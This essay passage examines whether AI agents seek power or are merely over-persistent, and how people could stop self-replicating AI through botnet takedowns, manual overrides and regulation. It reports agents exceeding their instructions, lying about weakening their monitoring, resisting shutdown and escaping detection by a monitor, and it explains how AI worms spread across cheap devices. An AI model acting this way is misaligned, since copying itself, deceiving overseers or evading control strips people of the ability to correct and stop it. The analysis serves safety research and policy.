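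Anthropic's September assessment favours over-persistence as the explanation. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real. When researchers re-ran Opus 4.7 from points midway through its incident, with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead with the attack much less often. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have less reason to respond to such clues.

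User complaints show a similar pattern. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. Its *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* classifies 43.4 per cent of reports as overeagerness, the largest category, 6.6 per cent as unauthorised access and 0.7 per cent as agents modifying themselves. An AI model sorted the reports, and users are more likely to notice an agent that does too much than one that quietly keeps a password.

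Over-persistence explains other findings less well. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but clearer evidence that it was not did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the researchers made the evidence unambiguous. The internal research model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most re-runs. Scientific American reports that in some of AISI's runs, agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, which desperation to finish cannot easily explain. An over-persistent agent would also seem to have little reason to lie about having weakened its monitoring, unless it expected the truth to interfere with its task.

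Researchers have produced clearer examples of power-seeking in staged situations. Anthropic has published simulated cases on its Alignment Science Blog in which models went against a user's instructions to pursue their own motives, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. In other experiments, language models controlling robots sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. These tests show that the behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* therefore leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

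On the published evidence, over-persistence explains most of the incidents better. It also requires fewer assumptions, since companies train agents to finish tasks and reward them when they appear to have finished. This explanation is less certain for the message board and the weakened monitoring.

### An experiment that could separate them

Working around a restriction in the middle of a task is weak evidence of whether an agent seeks power. Suppose that 60 per cent of over-persistent agents would work around the restriction, and 80 per cent of power-seeking ones. Someone who first put the chance that an agent sought power at 1 per cent should raise it to only about 1.3 per cent after seeing this behaviour.

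Researchers can learn more from what an agent does with access it does not need. They could ask an agent to warm a house by seven in the morning and leave the password for the front-door lock, which the task does not require, where the agent will find it. At seven they would tell the agent that the task was over and withdraw its access. An over-persistent agent would have no task left to pursue, but a power-seeking one might save the password or create a second account for later. If 1 per cent of over-persistent agents and 30 per cent of power-seeking ones would do this, a single clear case would raise the same observer's estimate that the agent is power-seeking from 1 to about 23 per cent.

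The researchers would also need a comparison in which the password did help with the task, perhaps because the heating controls were in a locked room. Agents that took it only when it was useful would show persistence. Language models sometimes do pointless things, so the researchers would have to find the same pattern across many unrelated tasks, preferably with signs of concealment. They would also have to make the house convincing, since an agent that recognised a test might behave better than usual.

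The distinction between over-persistence and power-seeking becomes less useful as tasks get longer. An agent told to keep a house warm indefinitely would be in much the same position as Omohundro's chess robot. Because the agent's task never ends, extra passwords and protection from being replaced might always help it. Over-persistence on a broad, permanent task could therefore lead to the behaviour people fear from power-seeking. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a related point from Dean Ball of OpenAI, that new risks can emerge as AI systems become able to work for longer. A home agent's task is likely to be longer than that of almost any agent researchers have tested.

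### Why a clean record may not be reassuring

Millions of thermostats have run for years without trying to control anyone, but their record is almost worthless as evidence about AI agents. A thermostat can only turn the boiler on or off, and neither option would give it more access or stop the resident from replacing it. It would therefore have the same record whether or not capable machines tend to seek power.

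A clean record is evidence of good behaviour only if the system had chances to misbehave. If agents had 300 realistic chances to keep access they did not need and never did, we could be about 95 per cent confident that they would keep it less than 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged records, and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. That is reassuring about break-ins of this kind, but most of the 481 million records showed no sign of internet access, so in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to break into a real system. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.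 METR warns that its own list of incidents may lack much more severe ones that companies did not catch or report.

An AI agent may have a clean record because its abilities are limited, just as a thermostat may have one because its options are limited. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the danger of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the danger was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would detect a higher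 risk.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusion changed. If METR is right, the low risk in 2026 may not last, because companies are working hard to make their models more capable. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

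## Whether people could switch the systems off

If AI agents become more capable before companies learn to make them behave reliably, people will need to be able to stop the ones that go wrong. A household can stop its own heating agent at the fuse box, but that does not help if the agent has copied itself to a million televisions in other people's homes, because no single switch turns them all off. A hospital can cut the power to its own equipment, but patients may die if it does.

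### Botnets and how the authorities stop them

Criminals have been taking over large numbers of connected devices for ten years without needing AI, so police and security companies have had plenty of practice at stopping programs that run on hijacked devices.

Mirai, a botnet that infected devices such as cameras and routers in 2016, ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device erased it. But a device that still had its factory password could be infected again within minutes. The three men behind Mirai pleaded guilty in 2017. By then one of them had published the code, and other criminals were running their own versions.

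Google estimated that the BadBox 2.0 botnet contained more than ten million devices when it sued the unnamed operators in July 2025. They included cheap TV boxes, tablets and projectors that run Android without Google's certification, and many were infected before their buyers unpacked them. The operators used the devices for advertising fraud and sold other criminals access to the owners' internet connections. Restarting an infected device does not remove the malicious software, and a factory reset may not remove it either. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency had internet providers redirect the traffic of about 30,000 devices infected with an earlier version, which cut them off from the servers that controlled them. The malicious software remained on the devices, and the agency advised owners to disconnect them.

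Botnet operators also adapt to takedowns. The Kimwolf botnet infected around two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. After opponents took down its command addresses several times in December 2025, its operators began publishing new ones through a blockchain, a record kept on so many computers that no single company can delete an entry. In March 2026, the United States, Germany and Canada nevertheless disrupted Kimwolf and three related botnets by seizing servers and domain names. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices.

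A botnet without a central server is harder to stop, but investigators have stopped one too. Gameover Zeus, which stole banking passwords, relayed commands from one infected computer to another. In 2014 police and security researchers from several countries broke up the network by sending the infected computers false addresses for one another.

Authorities have repeatedly stopped botnets from carrying out their operators' orders, though often only after months or years, and they have rarely removed the malware from the devices. Blocking the orders is enough when a person sends them remotely, but it would achieve much less against a program that carried its own AI model and needed no orders.

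### Experiments with AI that copies itself

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An AI system self-replicates when it copies itself to another machine and runs there without human help. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the tasks involved and found that they could not yet do all of them. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep their access to a machine.

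A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported complete successes in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave agents access to a network containing computers with security flaws. An agent succeeded if it broke into a computer and left a working AI model there with the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent and none for their predecessors, Opus 4 and GPT-5. An outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered this rise within twelve months the truly new part of the study.

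Claude and GPT installed Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves, so Qwen would carry out the next attack in the chain. Only Qwen replicated itself in the strict sense. A version with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts, while a version with 122 billion, from the previous generation, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent. If Opus 4.6 tried to install the smaller version on one machine, and each copy then made a single attempt on one more, the chance of three successes in a row would be 0.81 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 9 per cent. But a copy that could try ten machines would succeed on about three on average, and the chain would grow. The number of weak machines within reach therefore matters as much as the success rate.

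Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested such a chain in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next, around an openly available language model. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux and Windows computers and IoT devices. They had given the machines security flaws common in company networks. In seven days, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

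Repairing flaws, a standard remedy for worms, is also less effective against this one. An ordinary worm exploits a fixed list of flaws, so people can stop it by repairing them. The Toronto worm devised an attack for each machine and could try something else if the first attempt failed. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its language model had finished training.

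The worm did have a weak point, because the smaller devices on the network could not run the language model and sent their queries to infected computers with powerful graphics chips. If the researchers had switched off every computer with such a chip, the worm could not have planned its next attack from a light bulb or a camera. In October 2025, the need for powerful hardware looked like a general limit. *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025) described prototype malware that carried its own language model. Its maker thought the technique would work only on high-end desktops and a new class of laptops with AI chips.

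A year later, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic tested how far that limit still held. Their report of 12 October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes two main experiments. In the first, they ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. No single box could hold the model, so they divided it among 15, which cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. According to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the model produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At that speed, the model would take about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

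The second experiment tested whether a worm could spread between devices. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted the worm on one of them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). It was supposed to find the others, copy itself to them and get an AI model working on each. GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to carry out the whole sequence.

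So the model that completed the spread was larger than the one that ran on the TV boxes, and no model has publicly done both. Two other results suggest the gap may be closing. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

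The small models and Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen were given different tasks, so the small models' failure does not necessarily contradict Palisade's result. Palisade's Qwen also ran on a data-centre chip that costs thousands of dollars, while Anthropic was interested in models that would have to run on a cheap gadget.

### What the critics say

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports his objections that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the models were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman call their tests simplified. Saxton adds that they treat the results as an upper bound because no login was required, and quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

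The missing login would be a decisive objection if Anthropic had simulated a bank, but it is a weaker one for off-brand TV boxes, because Kimwolf spread largely through boxes that did leave such an entrance open. The instruction to spread matters more, because it means the experiment measured ability and provides no evidence that an AI would try to copy itself unprompted. That is a serious gap in the case that AI might take control through devices, but it should not much reassure anyone worried about criminals, who can give the same instruction. Air and colleagues similarly concede in their own study that an AI acting on its own would face additional barriers.

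Palisade's targets were also easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, called the test environments soft and thought that even moderate monitoring would make the result less alarming. A copied model is conspicuous because it is so large. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Sending it from a home that can upload 20 megabits a second would take an hour and a half and probably disrupt the family's video calls. A company that monitors its network should notice a transfer of that size, but few households monitor theirs. The Toronto worm does not show how well a worm could avoid detection, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding.

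Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 on their tests by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at the same rate, and that small self-copying systems might be possible soon afterwards. By early December nobody had publicly reported a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on these tests. A model that does so by the new year will have passed only a simplified test, and a real network would be harder.

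### How fast could a worm grow?

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubles every three days and nothing removes any copies, one copy becomes 1,048,576 (2²⁰) after 60 days. That rate is slow for a worm; Mirai doubled about every 75 minutes when it first appeared.

Removal makes an enormous difference. If people remove a share q of the copies in every three-day period, one copy becomes, on average,

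N = (2 × (1 − q))²⁰

copies after 60 days. With q at 30 per cent, N is 1.4²⁰, or about 840 instead of a million. At 50 per cent the number stays level, and above that it shrinks. If people remove 60 per cent every three days, a worm with 1,000 copies is down to about 12 after two months.

People can therefore stop a worm from growing without finding every copy, as long as they find copies faster than it makes new ones. Nobody knows what q would be for a worm with its own AI model. It could be low, because millions of people have kept BadBox devices plugged in without noticing anything wrong. It could also fall as the worm learned which copies people had found. But internet providers can block traffic from thousands of homes at once, and makers can repair devices that accept their updates. If copies downloaded their weights from a public website instead of carrying them, the worm would have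 a central weak point, because the site's operator could block the downloads.

The worm would also run short of hardware. If each copy of the 26-billion-parameter model needs 15 TV boxes, a million copies need 15 million, more than the whole BadBox 2.0 botnet. Each copy would take over 14 hours to produce 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which is not an unusual amount for an AI agent. It would take longer if the 15 boxes were in different homes and had to exchange data over the internet. People would have time to unplug a box before the model finished reasoning.

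Smaller models are faster but less competent. Saxton put one with a billion parameters on the cheap single-board computer that runs the lights at home, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second. Saxton did not connect the model to any real lights. It passed six of eight checks. It gave the right command to set the kitchen light to 40 per cent, but when asked to turn on a garage light that was not on its list of devices, it issued a command instead of refusing. This was one evening's test of an old and very small model. Small models are improving quickly, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how well a model on such a computer will perform in two years.

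### Why spreading is not ruling

A self-copying AI might be impossible to eliminate and still command no one. Similarly, rats live in almost every large city, and no city has managed to get rid of them, but they don't command the people who live there.

BadBox 2.0 is the best real example of control over devices without control over people. Its operators could send commands to more than ten million devices. They wanted advertising money and would have earned less if they had attracted the owners' attention. If they had wanted the owners to obey them, they would have had very little means of making them do so. They could have displayed a threat on a TV box's screen, but the family could have thrown away the $55 box.

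To rule people through devices, an AI would need devices that can hurt or confine them, such as locks, cars or medical equipment. It would also have to enforce its orders for months while people looked for ways to disconnect it. The replication experiments tested none of this. Of the five premises of a takeover, copying provides persistence and only a small part of the reach, but not an unintended goal or a reason to seek power.

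Persistence would matter much more if an AI already had power from another source, such as money or access to the computers of many companies. If such an AI could restart from forgotten devices, shutting down its data centre would no longer be enough to stop it. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade, also quoted by Futurism, fears that the world is heading towards rogue AI that no one could shut down. Such an AI would have to be much more capable than anything a TV box can run, and the experiments so far provide little evidence of how close it is.

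A worm can also do great harm without controlling people or making them work for it. Guan and colleagues cite NotPetya, a worm that locked up the computers of companies around the world in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion of damage.

### When Amazon's servers failed

Sometimes a single switch can turn off every device, but the shutdown itself causes trouble. On 20 October 2025 a fault at an Amazon data-centre region in Virginia cut off a large part of the internet for much of the day. Two automatic processes that maintained the address of an important database interfered with each other and left the address blank. The software could not repair the mistake, so engineers corrected it by hand. The database was back within about three hours, but services that depended on it took until the afternoon to recover.

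In people's homes, Ring doorbells stopped sending alerts, and Alexa stopped answering or missed the morning alarm. Eight Sleep beds have a cover that heats and cools and, on some models, a base that raises the head. Owners reported that some beds stayed too hot and others stayed tilted, because the app could adjust them only through the company's servers. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and within days the company let owners control the bed directly from a phone over Bluetooth. An app that opens a door lock through Amazon's servers would have failed in the same way, but most connected locks also have a keypad or a keyhole, and these kept working.

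The outage involved no attempt to control anyone, but deliberately shutting down the same servers, perhaps to stop an AI running on them, would have affected people's homes in much the same way. It therefore shows roughly how much disruption such a shutdown would cause. Most households would face little, since a person can unplug the bed and sleep on a cold mattress. The company gave the bed's owners direct control only after the failure, although it had evidently been able to do so all along.

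### Why a hospital hesitates

A hospital that loses its computers for a day has serious problems. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 affected about a third of the hospital trusts in England and forced the health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Some emergency departments sent ambulances elsewhere. Staff went back to pen and paper, which worked for a while because most life-support machines, such as ventilators, do not need a network. If hospitals come to rely on AI agents to adjust drug pumps or decide who needs a bed, they will find it harder to go back to pen and paper.

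Stopping a system is worthwhile if p × h is greater than c, where p is the probability that the system is dangerous, h is the harm it would do if left running, and c is the loss from stopping it. This means p must be greater than c/h. Suppose a family would lose £50 worth of comfort by turning off its heating agent, and a bad agent could do £5,000 of damage. The family should turn it off if it thinks the chance that something is wrong is above 1 per cent. Suppose that stopping a hospital's system would lead to two deaths on average, while leaving a dangerous one running would lead to twenty. The hospital's threshold is 10 per cent. If both think there is a 5 per cent chance that their system is dangerous, the family should switch its agent off and the hospital should leave its system running.

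The hospital's managers would be acting sensibly and would still be unable to use the switch in front of them. This is the most serious form of the loop of delegation, because each task they hand over raises c. An AI that aimed to keep running could do so without fighting anyone if it became too expensive to replace. A company could keep the hospital's contract in the same way.

The hospital could lower its threshold by practising working without the system. If practice meant that a shutdown would cause only 0.2 deaths on average, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent, the same as the family's. The numbers are invented, but whatever the true figures, a good fallback makes it reasonable to act on a weaker suspicion, while the problem may still be small.

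A power grid is harder to stop than a hospital because supply has to match demand from second to second, and almost everything else depends on the grid. When the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, engineers needed until the early hours of the next day to restore it. They had to restore it in stages because power stations need electricity to start up and each region has to be balanced before it rejoins the rest. No government would choose to cause such a blackout to stop a program it only suspected of misbehaving.

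But the people who run a grid can stop relying on the software without turning off the power. In December 2015, attackers hacked three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of the network manually for months. They could do this because the old equipment still had manual controls and enough employees knew how to use them. A newer grid with fewer staff might have taken longer to recover.

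### Dials, keys and local control

The Ukrainian breakers are a good model for a manual override, which has to work directly on the actuator without going through the software, as a key in a lock or a hand valve on a radiator does. A stop button in an app doesn't meet this requirement because it depends on the same software, or on a server that may be gone. People also need to be able to use the override in the conditions in which they will need it. The Ethiopian Airlines crew could not use theirs because the air pressed too hard on the tail.

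A manual control costs very little in a home. A dial on the heat pump, for perhaps £50, would have left the invented family in a much better position when the subscription doubled. It would have removed only some of the obstacles to leaving, because it would not have cancelled the supplier's tariff or looked after the grandfather. It would also have been useless against copies of an agent in other people's homes, since a manual control protects only the people who can reach it.

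With local control, the software that controls devices runs inside the home, so the lights still work if the maker goes bankrupt or its servers fail. Matter, an industry standard introduced in 2022, lets products from different makers work together this way over a home network. A household that relies on local control can also disconnect from the internet to keep out intruders and the maker without losing its heating, but this would not stop an AI agent that runs locally.

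Households can largely avoid that problem by using fixed rules instead of another AI model as the local fallback. A rule that keeps a room at 20 degrees needs neither a language model nor a second password. If people do want a local model, Saxton's garage light example suggests checking its commands separately. The model's instructions listed the permitted devices, but the model ignored the list. Saxton concludes that something outside the model has to compare each command with the list and reject any that do not belong. A simple program could do this, and a more capable model could not persuade it to accept a forbidden command, though the model might try to bypass it.

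Larger institutions have to spend more, because a hospital or an electricity company needs staff who practise working by hand, spare equipment, and paper copies of information normally looked up on a screen. This looks like waste in a year when nothing fails. A manager under pressure to cut costs can remove it without anyone noticing, and a competitor that never had it will be cheaper. Manual fallbacks are therefore unlikely to survive in most places unless the law requires them.

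### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's main law on the security of connected products, the Cyber Resilience Act, came into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, when most of the other duties begin, makers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and must choose secure default settings, prevent unauthorised access and let users reset a product to its original state. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

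These rules should help against a worm, with or without AI, because they reduce the number of machines it can enter. In the growth formula, this slows the doubling and lowers the total it can reach. The reporting duty should help defenders respond sooner, which raises the rate of removal. But the Act will not affect most of the devices already in people's homes, because its security requirements cover older products only if their makers substantially change them after the deadline. Enforcement will also be hardest where it matters most, because an anonymous seller of $55 TV boxes on an online marketplace has less to fear from a fine than Philips or Google.

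The Act does much less about systems that people depend on too much to switch off. It requires makers to protect a product's essential and basic functions even after a security incident, and a strict regulator might conclude that a bed must lower itself when the servers are down. But the Act does not require makers to provide a manual backup such as a dial or a keyhole, keep their servers running, or let customers move to another company's servers. It also excludes cars and medical devices, such as a hospital's drug pumps, which have their own safety laws.

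One of its provisions even strengthens the maker's position. Where automatic security updates are suitable for a product, the maker must switch them on by default, although the user can turn them off. This protects well against botnets, because most people never install updates themselves. It also preserves the maker's ability to change or disable what it has sold, and a customer who turns off the updates to prevent this loses the protection. A front-door lock that stays in place for fifteen years could go without updates for the last ten.
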